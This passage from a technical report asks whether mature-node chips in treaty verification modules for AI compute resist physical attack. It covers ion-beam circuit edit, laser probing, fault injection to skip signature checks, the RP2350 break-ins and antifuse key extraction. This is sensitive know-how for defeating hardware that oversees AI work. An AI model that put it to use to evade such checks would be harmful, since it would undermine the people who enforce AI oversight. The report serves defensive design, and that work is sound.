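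A 28 nm chip with ten metal layers is therefore harder to attack from the front than an older chip with fewer layers. According to *Tamper Resistance*, smartcard chips of about 2007 were made on 180 and 130 nm processes and typically had seven metal layers. Those layers were already a bigger obstacle to optical attacks from the front than the feature size was. But metal layers don't protect either chip from attacks through the back. In *Security of the IC Backside*, a conference talk, Nedospasov argued that burying sensitive signals under more metal had made the back a more attractive target. Wang, Forte and colleagues (2017), in *Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits*, knew of no defence that adequately protected the back.

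Editing from the back is still difficult. The hole has to come up between transistors without destroying the ones that matter, and the operator has to stop within 20 nm of the right depth. Livengood and colleagues found that an edit usually requires a hole three to four times as wide as the node's nominal size, which works out to about 85 to 110 nm for a 28 nm chip and 270 to 360 nm for a 90 nm chip. EAG's smallest hole was 100 nm wide, so a 28 nm chip was close to the limit of its equipment and a 90 nm chip was well within it.

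### Are small nodes safe?

Circuit edit has reportedly worked on chips smaller than 28 nm, even if that size was near the limit in 2020. In the same note, EAG Laboratories acknowledges that many specialists believed the technique would stop working below 20 nm, but it announces successful edits on 7 nm chips for customers who were still developing them. EAG sells this service and gives no success rate, but other evidence also suggests that such small chips can be edited. *FinFET Transistor Output Drive Performance Modification by Focused Ion Beam* (2020) describes how engineers reduced the output of a 12 nm transistor group by trimming away half of its area from underneath. This removed the timing fault they were trying to fix. In *25 Jahre Chipkartenangriffe*, a talk on 25 years of smartcard attacks, Janke and Laackmann listed 22 nm chips with ten metal layers among those that an ion beam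 could modify. Both had professional reasons to know, since they worked on security at the chipmaker Infineon.

Expecting failure was reasonable because, according to EAG's note, no hole on most 20 and 28 nm designs can be both narrow enough and deep enough to reach the target directly. The laboratory instead works in stages. It opens a wide, shallow area, makes smaller windows in its floor, and does the fine work through those windows, so the last and narrowest hole is short. According to EAG, this is possible at any node if the operator can find a spot with enough clearance. Small features therefore restrict which wires an attacker can reach. A designer could use this by routing the few most important wires through the most crowded parts of the chip.

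Stopping at the right depth may be a harder problem than cutting a narrow hole. An operator watches a live image of the bottom of the hole and stops when the chosen metal layer appears. The image comes from particles that the beam knocks loose, so the operator can only see the layer by wearing it away. Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh (2016), in *Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit*, worked out how this changes as chips shrink. Suppose that every length becomes 0.7 times as large. A picture of the same quality needs the same number of ions in each picture element, but each element now covers only 0.7² of the area, so the beam digs 1/0.7² times as deep while making the picture. The metal layer is also thinner by a factor of 0.7. Relative to the layer's thickness, the damage per picture grows by

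1 ÷ 0.7³ ≈ 2.9

so the problem becomes about three times worse with each generation. Greenzweig and colleagues, who worked at Intel, considered it to be at the limit of feasibility by 2016.

The same formula shows roughly how much an older node would help the host. Wires on a 65 nm chip are about twice as coarse as on a 28 nm chip, so stopping on the right layer should be about eight (2³) times easier. Wires at 90 nm are about three times as coarse, which gives a factor of 27. These factors describe image quality, and the time and money the host needs would not fall in proportion. Still, they are large enough to turn a delicate operation into a routine one, and EAG mentions the common view that circuit edit works well only at 90 and 65 nm.

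Better tools have made up some of the difference. Thermo Fisher Scientific's 2022 data sheet for a commercial editing machine, the *Centrios HX Circuit Edit System*, gives an image resolution of 2.5 nm and lists edits from both front and back. Beams of lighter ions are narrower than gallium beams, and *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports that one of the newer types has cut trenches only 14 nm wide, with no more damage to the surrounding circuit than gallium causes. Lighter ions remove material more slowly, however, as Wang and colleagues point out for helium.

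Even experts sometimes destroy the chip they are editing. Nobody has a success rate of 100%, according to a 2023 introduction to circuit editing in a magazine from ASM International, a society for materials engineers. A company debugging a prototype can throw away a failed sample and try another. The host can do the same while it practises on spare modules, but each module in service has its own key, and a failed edit leaves the host with a dead module to explain. If a smaller node makes edits fail more often, it helps protect the modules in service, though it cannot stop a determined laboratory from learning how to edit them.

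### Reading transistors with a laser

The host can also read data through the back of the chip without touching a wire. Infrared light passes through silicon, reaches the transistors and reflects back, and the voltage inside a transistor slightly changes the reflection. Transistors also emit a few infrared photons when they switch. Both signals are faint, so the host normally has to run the same operation many times and add up the measurements. Designers can defeat this by mixing fresh random numbers into the computation on every run, so that no two runs are alike.

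Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2020) showed in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* how to read the data from a single run. They stopped the chip's clock to freeze its contents, made the supply voltage rise and fall at a known frequency, and scanned the chip with a laser. Light reflected from a transistor that is on varies at that frequency, while light from one that is off does not, so the "on" transistors appear as bright spots. A memory cell has two pairs of transistors. In each pair, one transistor is on if the cell stores a 1 and the other is on if it stores a 0, so the pattern of spots gives the bit.

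The team tested this on a programmable chip made on a 60 nm process while it encrypted data with a secret key. The chip split each bit of the key into several random parts, which reveal the bit only when all of them are combined. This protects against needles because an attacker can place only a few at once, and the most advanced needle station the team knew of had eight. The laser image included every part, so the team could read them all and recover the full key.

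Scanning all the registers, the small memories that hold data during a computation, took about two hours. When the team pretended not to know which register held what, they needed twelve scans and about two more hours of computing. They estimated that a commercial laboratory would charge $7,200 for the scans. If they knew where the key was, reading it from a version that split each bit into three parts would take 65 minutes and cost $325, not counting preparation of the chip. A host with the published design would know the key's location, so it would face the lower cost.

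For the attack to work, the back of the chip must be bare or the attacker must expose it, the attacker must be able to manipulate the supply voltage, and the data must stay still during the scan. If the clock is inside the chip, Krachenfels and colleagues suggest cutting the clock's wires with an ion beam and supplying a clock signal from outside. The attacker would then have to edit the chip successfully before reading it.

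Researchers disagree about how much the node matters here. The laser spot in the experiment was about 1 micrometre across, over fifteen times the number in the node's name. Krachenfels and colleagues argue that such comparisons mislead people into thinking chips with small transistors are safe, because the spot has to distinguish a stored 1 from a stored 0, which doesn't require resolving individual transistors. A lens pressed against the silicon reduces the spot to about 200 nm, and engineers have used such lenses to probe chips at nodes as small as 10 nm. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) is more sceptical, because at 7 nm and below one spot usually covers a cluster of logic gates, and the combined signal may be impossible to interpret.

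Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different circuits. Each register in the 60 nm experiment occupied about 7 by 9 micrometres, because programmable chips spread their registers out. A verification chip would probably be a custom design with tightly packed cells. On a 28 nm chip the cells are about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the 1-micrometre spot from an ordinary lens would mix signals from neighbouring cells, while a 200 nm spot could separate them. At 90 nm a cell would be roughly 2.5 micrometres tall, and the ordinary lens might be enough. *Tamper Resistance* adds that attackers have to thin the silicon to between 2 and 5 micrometres once features fall below 65 nm. A 65 or 90 nm node therefore spares the host a special lens and the risky thinning step, but a 28 nm chip is still well within the equipment's range.

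Chips with much smaller features can also be probed optically, at least for some purposes. The programme of ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025) includes a paper on optical methods for finding faults in chips made on processes below 5 nm. Finding a fault is easier than reading a secret because the engineers control the chip and can make it repeat any operation.

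### Power wiring on the back

The newest manufacturing processes block light from reaching the transistors through the back of the chip, as a side effect of moving the power wires. In older chips, these wires share the front with the signal wires. Manufacturers have begun to put them on the back, underneath the transistors, to make room and reduce losses. There they cover the transistors with metal that light cannot pass through. Manufacturers are introducing gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, at about the same time, but that change matters less to an attacker.

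*Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, presented in October 2026, states that laser probing and photon detection will no longer work on these chips. It proposes using an electron beam instead, which reads voltages without contact but needs a clear line of sight. This requires first cutting holes from the front through more than ten metal layers, and the paper uses simulations to find the few places where a hole can reach anything useful. Power rails on the back also make circuit edit harder because they block the usual way in, and a 2023 industry roadmap in the magazine *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* forecast that they would be circuit edit's greatest challenge.

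Engineers are already finding other ways to look inside these chips, because manufacturers need to find out why their own chips fail. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes probing and preparation methods that Intel can use to locate faults in them. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes using a heat-sensitive camera to find a faulty area in a chip made on a 2 nm process, then removing material through the power wiring to examine it. Neither paper reports reading a stored secret, and no one appears to have published a successful edit of a working chip with power wiring on its back. For now, putting the power wiring there is the strongest protection against probing that any manufacturing process gives a chip.

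A treaty could hardly use the new wiring, because only a few companies can make chips with it. Its metal would also block infrared inspection of an installed module. The protection may not last, since every chipmaker that adopts the wiring will pay for better tools to see past the metal.

### What the tools cost

The published prices span two decades, and none allows for inflation.

| Tool or service | Price | Year | Source |
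|---|---|---|---|
| New needle workstation | Tens of thousands of dollars, or over $100,000 for the best | 1999 | Kömmerling and Kuhn |
| Second-hand probing equipment | Under $10,000 | 1999 | Kömmerling and Kuhn |
| Ion-beam workstation | Under $500,000 | 1999 | Kömmerling and Kuhn |
| Ion-beam rental, per hour | A few hundred dollars | 1999 | Kömmerling and Kuhn |
| Ion-beam rental, per hour | A couple of hundred dollars | 2017 | Wang and colleagues |
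| Ion-beam rental, per hour | About $100 | 2020 | *Tamper Resistance* |
| One circuit edit by a laboratory | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | 2020 | EAG Laboratories |
| Laser microscope with operator, per hour | About $300 | 2020 | Krachenfels and colleagues |

The cheapest rentals are probably for general-purpose machines of the kind used in physics and materials laboratories. A machine that can edit a 7 nm chip presumably costs far more than the 1999 price. A host would want its own, since staff at a commercial laboratory might wonder why a customer was editing a treaty device. Even so, the cost would be trivial for a state hiding an AI programme worth billions of dollars. Once an edit has worked, EAG can repeat it on hundreds of chips.

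*Tamper Resistance* names experienced reverse engineers as the main shortage now that anyone can rent the equipment, and EAG stresses that the tools are far from automatic. A state with a chip industry will already have such people, because its manufacturers need them to debug their own products. It could attack a module made at 28 nm or 7 nm, but with a 65 or 90 nm module it could use older machines and less experienced staff, and would lose fewer modules to failed edits.

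## Are larger transistors easier to disturb with lasers and voltage glitches?

The host may be able to defeat the module without rewiring it or reading its key, by making it compute wrongly for a few billionths of a second just as it decides whether something is valid. Engineers call this fault injection. A laser pulse, a dip in the supply voltage or an electromagnetic pulse can cause the fault, and the chip usually works normally afterwards.

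### Skipping a check

Suppose the module accepts a software update only if the verifier has signed it. After checking the signature, the processor reaches an instruction that amounts to "if the signature is wrong, stop". If a disturbance makes the processor skip that instruction, the module installs whatever the host supplied. *On the application of Two-Photon Absorption for Laser Fault Injection attacks* (Selmke, Pollanka and colleagues, 2022) lists certificate checks among the security mechanisms that attackers can bypass this way.

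Attackers can control these errors closely. In a talk titled *Hardware attacks*, Dutertre (2018) described firing a laser at a small commercial microcontroller. The timing of the pulse determined which instruction the processor skipped, and its length determined how many were skipped.

The host could attack each report in the same way, by disturbing the comparison between a measurement and its limit, but it would have to succeed every time the accelerator broke the rules. A false update only has to get through once, because the host's own software then writes the reports. If the module keeps no record of rejected updates, the host can keep trying until one is accepted.

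Faults can also expose keys. An attacker runs the same calculation with and without a fault, then works backwards from the difference between the results. *Single-Bit DFA Using Multiple-Byte Laser Fault Injection* (Agoyan, Dutertre and colleagues, 2010) describes a version for AES, a standard encryption method, in which each fault changes one bit just before the last round of the calculation. Three such faults reveal one byte of that round's key about 97% of the time. After repeating this for the other 15 bytes, the attacker can calculate the main key. The first attack of this general kind, in 1997, recovered secret keys for RSA, which can sign messages as well as encrypt them, so an attestation key could be at risk too.

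Making the chip skip an instruction may take little precision, but the most efficient attacks for recovering a cryptographic key need a fault that changes only one byte or one bit. Larger transistors could help the host most with these attacks.

### How many memory cells fit under a laser spot?

When a laser shines through the back of a chip, the silicon absorbs some of the light, which frees electrons and leaves positively charged gaps called holes. These normally recombine without any effect. But a transistor that is off has a strong electric field at its output, which pulls the electrons and holes apart and creates a short pulse of current. In ordinary logic, any resulting error disappears soon after the light goes off, unless a register has already stored the wrong value. In a memory cell, the output of each of two inverters sets the input of the other, so a pulse that flips one also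 flips the other, and the error lasts until the chip writes a new value.

The stored bit determines which transistors are off, so a laser aimed at some points in a cell can only turn a 1 into a 0. An attacker who fires at one of these points and sees no error learns that the bit was already 0.

The argument that small transistors give protection starts from the size of the spot. Diffraction, the spreading of light waves, prevents an ordinary microscope lens from focusing infrared light to much less than 1 micrometre. Memory cells have kept shrinking, so the same spot covers more of them:

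cells covered = area of the spot ÷ area of one cell

A spot 1 micrometre across has an area of π × 0.5², or about 0.79 square micrometres. The cell areas below are typical of dense memory and vary between manufacturers.

| | 90 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one memory cell | About 1 square micrometre | About 0.13 square micrometres |
| Cells covered by a 1-micrometre spot | 0.8 | 6 |
| Cells covered by a 5-micrometre spot | 20 | 150 |

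By this calculation, a host could aim at a single cell on a 90 nm chip but would hit about six at once on a 28 nm chip. This assumes that everything under the laser spot changes and that the host is targeting dense memory, but either assumption could be wrong.

### Single-bit faults at 28 nm

In *Laser Fault Injection at the CMOS 28 nm Technology Node*, Dutertre, Beroulle and colleagues (2018) tested whether a laser could still change one bit at a time. They thinned the back of a 28 nm test chip to about 100 micrometres and fired the laser at a block of 64 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. At each position they stored a 0, fired and read the result, then did the same with a 1.

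A laser with a 1-micrometre spot caused 136 faults at the lower of two pulse energies, of which 96 changed one bit and 40 changed two. At twice the energy, it caused 215 faults, of which 149 changed one bit, 62 changed two and 4 changed three. About 70% of the faults were single-bit at both energies. Dutertre's talk also lists one shot that changed 20 bits, which the paper leaves out.

The team then attacked a working AES circuit on the same chip, using a 5-micrometre laser spot and pulses that lasted one clock cycle. They caused 26,380 faults, and 73.6% of them changed a single bit, more than the team had expected from such a large spot. They could not identify another 25% with certainty, and most of those affected five to eight bytes. These percentages exclude shots that had no effect, so they are not the odds of success on each attempt. But some areas consistently gave single-bit faults,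 and a host could look for those areas on spare modules before attacking one in service.

A large spot can have a small effect because the beam is brightest in the middle. If the pulse is only just strong enough to cause a fault, it does so only near the centre. For a beam of the usual bell-shaped brightness, with its width measured at half the peak:

width of the disturbed area = width of the spot × √(log₂(pulse energy ÷ threshold energy))

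The 5-micrometre spot began to cause faults in the flip-flops at 0.4 nanojoules. At 0.5 nanojoules, the formula gives a disturbed area 2.8 micrometres wide, and all eight recorded faults changed a single bit. At 5 nanojoules, it gives 9.5 micrometres, and only 9 of 31 faults changed a single bit. Strong pulses can also leave a chip unresponsive, according to *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026), an account of a laser attack on the RP2350 microcontroller.

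The flip-flops were also large, each measuring 1.2 by about 4.5 micrometres, roughly forty times the area of a dense 28 nm memory cell. By the same formula, a 1-micrometre spot would disturb an area as small as one of those memory cells only if the pulse energy were within about 12% of the threshold. Charge drifting sideways through the silicon, which the formula ignores, would make the host's task even harder.

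Direct evidence on dense memory comes from nodes larger than 28 nm. Earlier experiments on programmable chips changed individual memory bits at 90 nm and, with limitations, at 45 nm. Dutertre and colleagues note that the 45 nm experiments used a 4-micrometre laser spot, which must have covered many cells. *Large Laser Spots and Fault Sensitivity Analysis*, by Schellenberg, Finkeldey and colleagues, nevertheless suggests that 45 nm might be close to the limit for hitting single transistors. So a 28 nm chip may well make it harder to change one chosen bit of a stored program or key. It protects the processor's current instruction or the result of a check much less, because these usually pass through flip-flops.

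Better optics could also shrink the laser spot. A lens pressed against the silicon gives a 200 nm spot, which would fit inside a memory cell made on a 28 nm process, although the charge freed by the light would spread beyond the spot.

Selmke and colleagues tried another approach on microcontrollers, using laser pulses at a wavelength that silicon does not normally absorb. The pulses were so intense that an electron could absorb two photons at once. This two-photon absorption depends on the square of the brightness, which narrows the effective spot by a factor of √2. But the longer wavelength widens the spot, and at about 1,500 nm the two changes cancel out. At 1,200 nm, the spot would be only about 20% narrower than that of an ordinary 1,064 nm laser. The host would gain more from not having to thin the silicon than from the narrower spot.

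### Attacks that work with a large spot

An attacker can sometimes use timing to compensate for a laser spot too wide to hit only one byte. Agoyan and colleagues used a 5.5-micrometre laser spot on a 350 nm chip and hit several bytes of memory at once. Neighbouring cells held matching bits of different bytes, so a shot could change one bit in each of several bytes. The team fired after the chip had finished with the other bytes but before it used the one they wanted, so the encryption went wrong as if only one bit had changed.

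Schellenberg and colleagues blurred their laser spot to about 45 micrometres on a 250 nm chip, to cover as many transistors as a focused spot would on a much smaller node. They ended each pulse just before the clock tick at which the chip stored its result. The logic starts to correct itself when the light goes off, but how long this takes depends on the data, so some inputs produced errors and others did not. From 1,000 encryptions for each byte of the key, the team worked out how every other byte differed from the first. That left only 256 possible keys, one for each value of the first byte, which a computer can try almost instantly.

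They conclude that small transistors offer no inherent protection against lasers. They estimate that the circuit they attacked would still measure about 10 by 13 micrometres on an 11 nm chip, while a good lens can focus the beam to 1.7 micrometres. At 28 nm, the same circuit would measure roughly 26 by 35 micrometres, so the size of the spot is unlikely to stop the host. They did not test an 11 nm chip, and timing the attack would be harder, because a logic gate that takes about 41 trillionths of a second to respond at 250 nm takes about 5 trillionths at 40 nm.

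Petryk, Kabin and colleagues (2025), in *Case Study*, expect precise single-bit faults to become infeasible as transistors shrink. They think attackers will instead use lasers to amplify a chip's power consumption, since small variations in power can reveal a key. They tried this on a 250 nm circuit that performs elliptic-curve multiplication, the arithmetic behind many digital signatures. A single power measurement without the laser revealed 91% of the secret number's bits. With the laser at five different settings, the figure was between 89% and 92%, which is about as much as it varied between measurements without the laser. They injected no faults and tested no chips with small transistors, so they did not test their prediction. The 28 nm results count against it, at least for flip-flops.

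### A different kind of transistor

Some results that seem to show that smaller nodes are harder to disturb come from a change in the transistor's structure. In an ordinary ("bulk") chip, the transistors sit directly in the silicon wafer, and a laser can free charge throughout a large volume beneath them. In a fully depleted silicon-on-insulator (FD-SOI) chip, each transistor sits in a very thin film of silicon above a layer of insulating oxide, which keeps most of the charge below from reaching it.

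*Laser attacks on integrated circuits* (Dutertre, De Castro and colleagues, 2014) compared 90 nm bulk transistors with 28 nm FD-SOI ones. The laser produced a current of 5 to 6 milliamps in the bulk transistors. In two FD-SOI transistors it produced 8 and 27 microamps, hundreds of times less. The current halved when the laser was moved 4 micrometres away from an FD-SOI transistor, compared with 80 micrometres for a bulk one.

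De Castro, Dutertre and colleagues (2015), in *Figure of merits of 28nm Si technologies for implementing laser attack resistant*, cited this comparison as evidence that old technologies are far more sensitive to lasers than recent ones. The comparison doesn't establish that, because both the node and the type of transistor changed. Their own experiment is more informative because it compared 28 nm transistors of equal size that differed only in type. The laser produced about 80 times as much current in the bulk transistor as in the other type, and the bulk transistor's sensitive area measured 10 by 13 micrometres instead of 5 by 7.

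FD-SOI's advantage is smaller than the factor of 80 suggests, because less current is enough to cause an error in an FD-SOI circuit. The laser supplied an estimated nine times the current needed to upset the next logic gate in the bulk circuit, and five times the current needed in the FD-SOI circuit. The pulses lasted 50 microseconds, much longer than an attacker would want, and shorter pulses produce less current in both types of circuit.

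Later tests on complete circuits point to a larger benefit. CEA (2025), the French research organisation, reported that causing a fault took up to 150 times as much effort on a 22 nm FD-SOI process as on 28 nm bulk. Nenni (2025) reports in *FD-SOI* that the time to the first fault rose from about ten minutes to ten hours, and that excessive power permanently damaged some circuits. Soitec, CEA's partner in the tests, sells the wafers for FD-SOI chips, so it has an interest in the result. Ten hours is a short time for a state, although permanent damage could expose the attempt.

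FD-SOI is available at 28 nm, so the parties could have this protection and still use a mature node. But fewer plants make FD-SOI chips than ordinary 28 nm chips, which weakens one of the main reasons for choosing an old process.

### Glitches in voltage and timing

To use a laser, the host normally has to open the chip's package, which an inspector might notice. The host can create a voltage glitch through the module's power connections, or an electromagnetic pulse with only a small coil held close to the chip. Both methods are cheaper than a precise laser and may leave less evidence.

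They work mainly by upsetting the chip's timing. At each tick of the clock, registers store the results of the logic in front of them. The results are right only if

time for signals to cross the logic < time between clock ticks

When the supply voltage drops, transistors switch more slowly, so signals may arrive late. An attacker who controls the clock can instead bring one tick forward, so registers store their values too early. An electromagnetic pulse induces currents in the chip's wiring, which can have similar effects.

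The host doesn't need to aim at a particular transistor to use any of these methods. The supply voltage and the clock reach the whole chip, and Schellenberg and colleagues describe the area that an electromagnetic pulse affects as very large. *SoK* (2025), a survey of fault attacks, likewise reports that glitches often affect entire systems, while lasers affect a small area. Wider wires or larger memory cells therefore give the host little extra control.

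The node can still matter indirectly. Chips on newer processes often run faster, so a glitch has to be shorter to disturb one step without disturbing the next. Capacitors on the chip and circuit board tend to smooth out very short glitches. But newer chips also run at lower voltages, which may leave them less margin when the voltage drops. The first effect would make newer chips harder to glitch and the second would make them easier, but the design of the module's power supply and clock could easily outweigh both. This conclusion is inferred from how glitches work, because a fair test would need the same circuit built on several nodes.

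Defences against glitches do not depend much on the node either. Selmke and colleagues consider them relatively easy to design because the attacker cannot restrict a glitch to one part of the chip. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) proposes on-chip detectors that designers could add at any node.

### The mature node's share of the risk

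The node matters most when the host wants to change one particular bit in dense memory. Moving from 90 to 28 nm raises the number of memory cells under the smallest ordinary laser spot from about one to about six. A designer can make such a change less useful by storing a critical setting as a long pattern of bits, so that no single flip turns "locked" into "unlocked". This would need very little extra memory on a small chip.

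The process node matters much less when the host is trying to make the chip skip a check. A laser can still change single flip-flops at 28 nm, and a voltage glitch does not depend on cell size. The module's design therefore has to provide the defence, for example by repeating the check at unpredictable moments so that the host needs several well-timed faults in one attempt.

A smaller node would give only limited protection. At 14 nm, a 1-micrometre laser spot would cover about a dozen memory cells, but attacks that rely on timing might still work. In 2018, Dutertre left open the question of how lasers affect 14 nm chips. These experiments don't give the parties a strong reason to reject 28 nm because of fault injection, and a 65 or 90 nm chip would let the host aim somewhat more precisely.

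## How hard is it to steal the key from a real mature-node chip?

Most of the experiments described so far tested one technique on one circuit, but a thief needs a complete route to a secret that a finished chip was designed to hide. Such thefts are publicly documented in unusual detail for the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) from the British company Raspberry Pi, which paid people to break it. The chip costs about a dollar and has several defences against tampering. TSMC makes it on a 40 nm process with eight metal layers, so its features are somewhat coarser than those of a 28 nm chip.

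### The challenge

According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company launched the chip in August 2024 and offered $10,000 to the first person who could recover a 128-bit secret number from its permanent memory. Like an attestation key, the number was stored permanently on the chip, and outsiders were not supposed to be able to read it.

The chip runs only programs that carry a valid signature, and it can lock parts of its memory against reading. Glitch detectors halt the chip when they sense a disturbance in the supply voltage. A small extra processor double-checks important steps and inserts random delays, so an attacker cannot easily predict when each step will happen. Two independent security firms spent months testing the signature check and the glitch detectors before the launch, according to IOActive, a security company that later entered the contest.

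Nobody won in the first month. Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It ended up with four valid entries and paid $20,000 for each. A fifth attack came from Hextree, a firm it had hired to test the chip. All five required physical access, which the host of a verification module would have.

### Four attacks that leave the chip working

Aedan Cullen cut the power to the permanent memory while the chip was reading its security settings at startup. To detect power faults, the chip also reads a test word with a fixed value. But if the memory loses power just after that read, it keeps returning the same word. The chip therefore received the test word in place of its settings, and its bits happened to switch debugging on. Cullen could then read the secret through the debugging port.

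Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to make the processor skip one instruction during a restart and then run his own unsigned program. The work took him several months and included many dead ends. *Security through Transparency*, a talk by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, explains that the glitch detectors suited the chip's normal 150 MHz clock, while the code he attacked runs on a slower one.

Kévin Courdesses (courk 2025, *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget*) used a laser because the detectors were designed to catch voltage glitches. He ground away part of the package and fired a pulse into the back of the chip. The chip then checked the signature of a genuine program but ran a different one. Hextree used a small coil to produce electromagnetic pulses local enough to escape the detectors, which measure only at certain places on the chip. Two well-timed faults stopped the chip from locking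 the part of its memory that held the secret.

| Attacker | Method | Published cost | Chip afterwards | Fixed in 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | Power cut to the memory | Well under $1,000 | Modified but working | Yes |
| Muench | Voltage glitch | Described only as inexpensive | Working | Yes |
| Courdesses | Home-built laser | Under €1,000 | Opened but working | Yes |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | None given | Working | Yes |
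| IOActive | Ion-beam imaging | $400 to $600 per hour, with operator | Destroyed | No |

The costs come from *Security Highlight* (2025), a review by Keysight, which sells test equipment. They exclude the attackers' time, which was probably the larger expense. Keysight adds that once someone had worked out the voltage attacks, an add-on circuit typically costing under $100 could repeat them.

None of these four attacks depended on the chip having large transistors. Cullen's attack relied on a badly chosen test word, and Muench's relied on what Raspberry Pi calls an unlucky arrangement of instructions. A 7 nm chip with the same design would probably have had the same weaknesses. Such weaknesses are hard to eliminate one by one. Keysight reports that in its simulations, 20 lines of code can contain about 20 places where a fault would help an attacker.

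The results also weaken the case for defending a module by repeating its checks at unpredictable moments. Hextree found that an attacker can detect the chip's random delays by measuring it from outside, and that its double fault worked fairly reliably. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimates of how hard it is to cause several faults, how well its glitch detectors work, and how much a laser attack costs. If the faults are independent and the attacker can retry freely, then

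average number of attempts = 1 ÷ (chance of first fault × chance of second fault)

For example, if an attack needs two faults and each works once in 100 tries, the attacker needs about 10,000 attempts, which take about 17 minutes at ten a second. A limit on failed attempts may therefore protect a module better than another check would.

### How permanent memory became harder to read

IOActive read the secret directly from the chip's memory cells, bypassing its software. The cheapest way for a chip to keep a key while the power is off is often a memory that the owner can write only once. Each stored bit is a lasting physical change, so an attacker might be able to see it. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes how seeing these changes became harder as they got smaller.

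| Type of memory | What happens when a bit is written | How to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser fuse | A laser cuts a metal strip on the top layer | Ordinary microscope, with no layers removed |
| Metal fuse, 1970s | A current melts a gap about 700 nm wide | Ordinary microscope |
| Later metal fuse | A current melts a smaller gap | Electron microscope, after removing any layers above |
| Silicide fuse | A current pushes the metal-rich coating of a silicon strip to one end | Electron microscope, after removing the layers above |
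| Early antifuse, such as one at 250 nm | A voltage punctures the insulation between two metal layers | Electron microscope, on a cut through the cell |
| Modern antifuse | A voltage punctures the insulation under a transistor's gate | Transmission electron microscope, on a very thin slice |

An antifuse starts as a gap and becomes a connection when the chip writes to it, whereas writing to a fuse breaks an existing connection. In the RP2350, each antifuse is a modified transistor about 0.57 by 0.44 micrometres in size. One end connects normally to an output wire. At the other end, the gate overlaps the channel, with only a very thin film of insulation between them.

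To store a 1, the chip puts a high voltage across this film until it ruptures. To read the bit, it puts a lower voltage on the gate, which turns the transistor on. If the film has ruptured, current flows from the gate through the hole and along the channel to the output wire, and the chip reads a 1. If the film is intact, no current flows and the chip reads a 0.

The film can be as little as 1 nm thick, and an ordinary scanning electron microscope cannot show whether it has a hole. Synopsys, which designed this memory block, therefore advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect using physical attack or reverse engineering techniques". At least one well-known security-testing firm also assumed that attackers could read other kinds of permanent memory but not antifuses.

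That confidence had some basis. A transmission electron microscope, which sends its beam through a thin slice of the sample, can show the hole. But a commercial laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues slightly over $3,000 to prepare and photograph each slice, and a slice shows one bit or at best a few neighbouring ones. They estimated that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars, even if the attacker knew exactly where it was. An attacker could instead measure the cells with tiny electrical probes, but only one cell at a time.

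Choosing an older node would probably not make the holes visible. Researchers made gate insulation about 1 nm thick more than twenty years ago, and the insulation on 90 nm chips is only a few nanometres thick. Much older processes have thicker insulation, but there is little reason to use one for a treaty chip.

### How an ion beam reveals the bits

Zonenberg and colleagues avoided the problem by looking for the hole's electrical effect with passive voltage contrast, a technique chipmakers already use to find faults. They dissolved the package in acid, then ground and milled away all the metal wiring above the memory. This exposed the tops of the vertical plugs that had connected the memory cells to the wires. They then scanned these plugs with a weak ion beam.

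The beam leaves positive charge wherever it lands. It also knocks electrons out of the surface, and a detector collects them to form an image. If a plug becomes strongly positive, it pulls the electrons back, so few reach the detector and the plug looks dark. If the charge can drain away, the plug looks bright.

The charge drains easily from a cell that stores a 1, through the transistor and the hole in the insulation, but not from a cell that stores a 0. No charge could drain if the ion beam didn't also charge the gate wires just enough to turn the transistors partly on. An electron beam has the opposite charge and keeps the transistors off, so every cell looks the same. Under the ion beam, the cells differed enough in brightness for software to read the bits reliably.

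The image only has to separate plugs that are hundreds of nanometres apart, not resolve a hole one or two nanometres across, so the hole's small size gave little protection.

### Two bits for every bright spot

The attack is limited because it reads cells in pairs. Each plug serves two cells, one in each of two neighbouring rows of memory, and the beam turns on both transistors at once. The plug looks bright if at least one cell stores a 1 and dark if both store a 0, so its brightness gives only the OR of the two bits.

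How much this protects a key depends on what the neighbouring row contains. If that row is blank, the image shows the key exactly. Zonenberg and colleagues think it will often be blank, because the RP2350 locks memory a whole page at a time, so a designer is likely to give a key its own page and leave the rest of the page empty.

If the neighbouring row contains unrelated random bits, a quarter of the plugs are dark on average, and each of these reveals a 0. Each bright plug leaves two chances in three that the key bit is a 1, which amounts to about 0.92 bits of uncertainty. For a 128-bit key, the total is

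128 × ¾ × 0.92 ≈ 88 bits

Searching that many possibilities is far beyond an ordinary computer. But a designer can do better, with no drawback, by storing the opposite of each key bit in the neighbouring cell. One cell in every pair then stores a 1, so all the plugs look bright and an attacker can learn nothing about the key from the image.

This protection may be temporary. An attacker might use the ion beam to connect one row's gate wire to ground, which would keep that row's transistors off and let the attacker read the other row alone. Zonenberg and colleagues said in an August 2025 talk that their first attempt at this had failed and that they had not had time to try again. They suggested scattering the key across the whole memory and combining the pieces mathematically, so that an attacker would need to make up to about 2,000 such edits. A state could probably automate some of this,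 but each edit would risk damaging the only copy of the key.

### The price of a key

The attacker prepares once but must repeat the extraction for each chip. The technical report *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to study the chip and develop the method on spare samples. The team needed about three days and two test chips to work out which cell held which bit. A published design would save the host most of that time.

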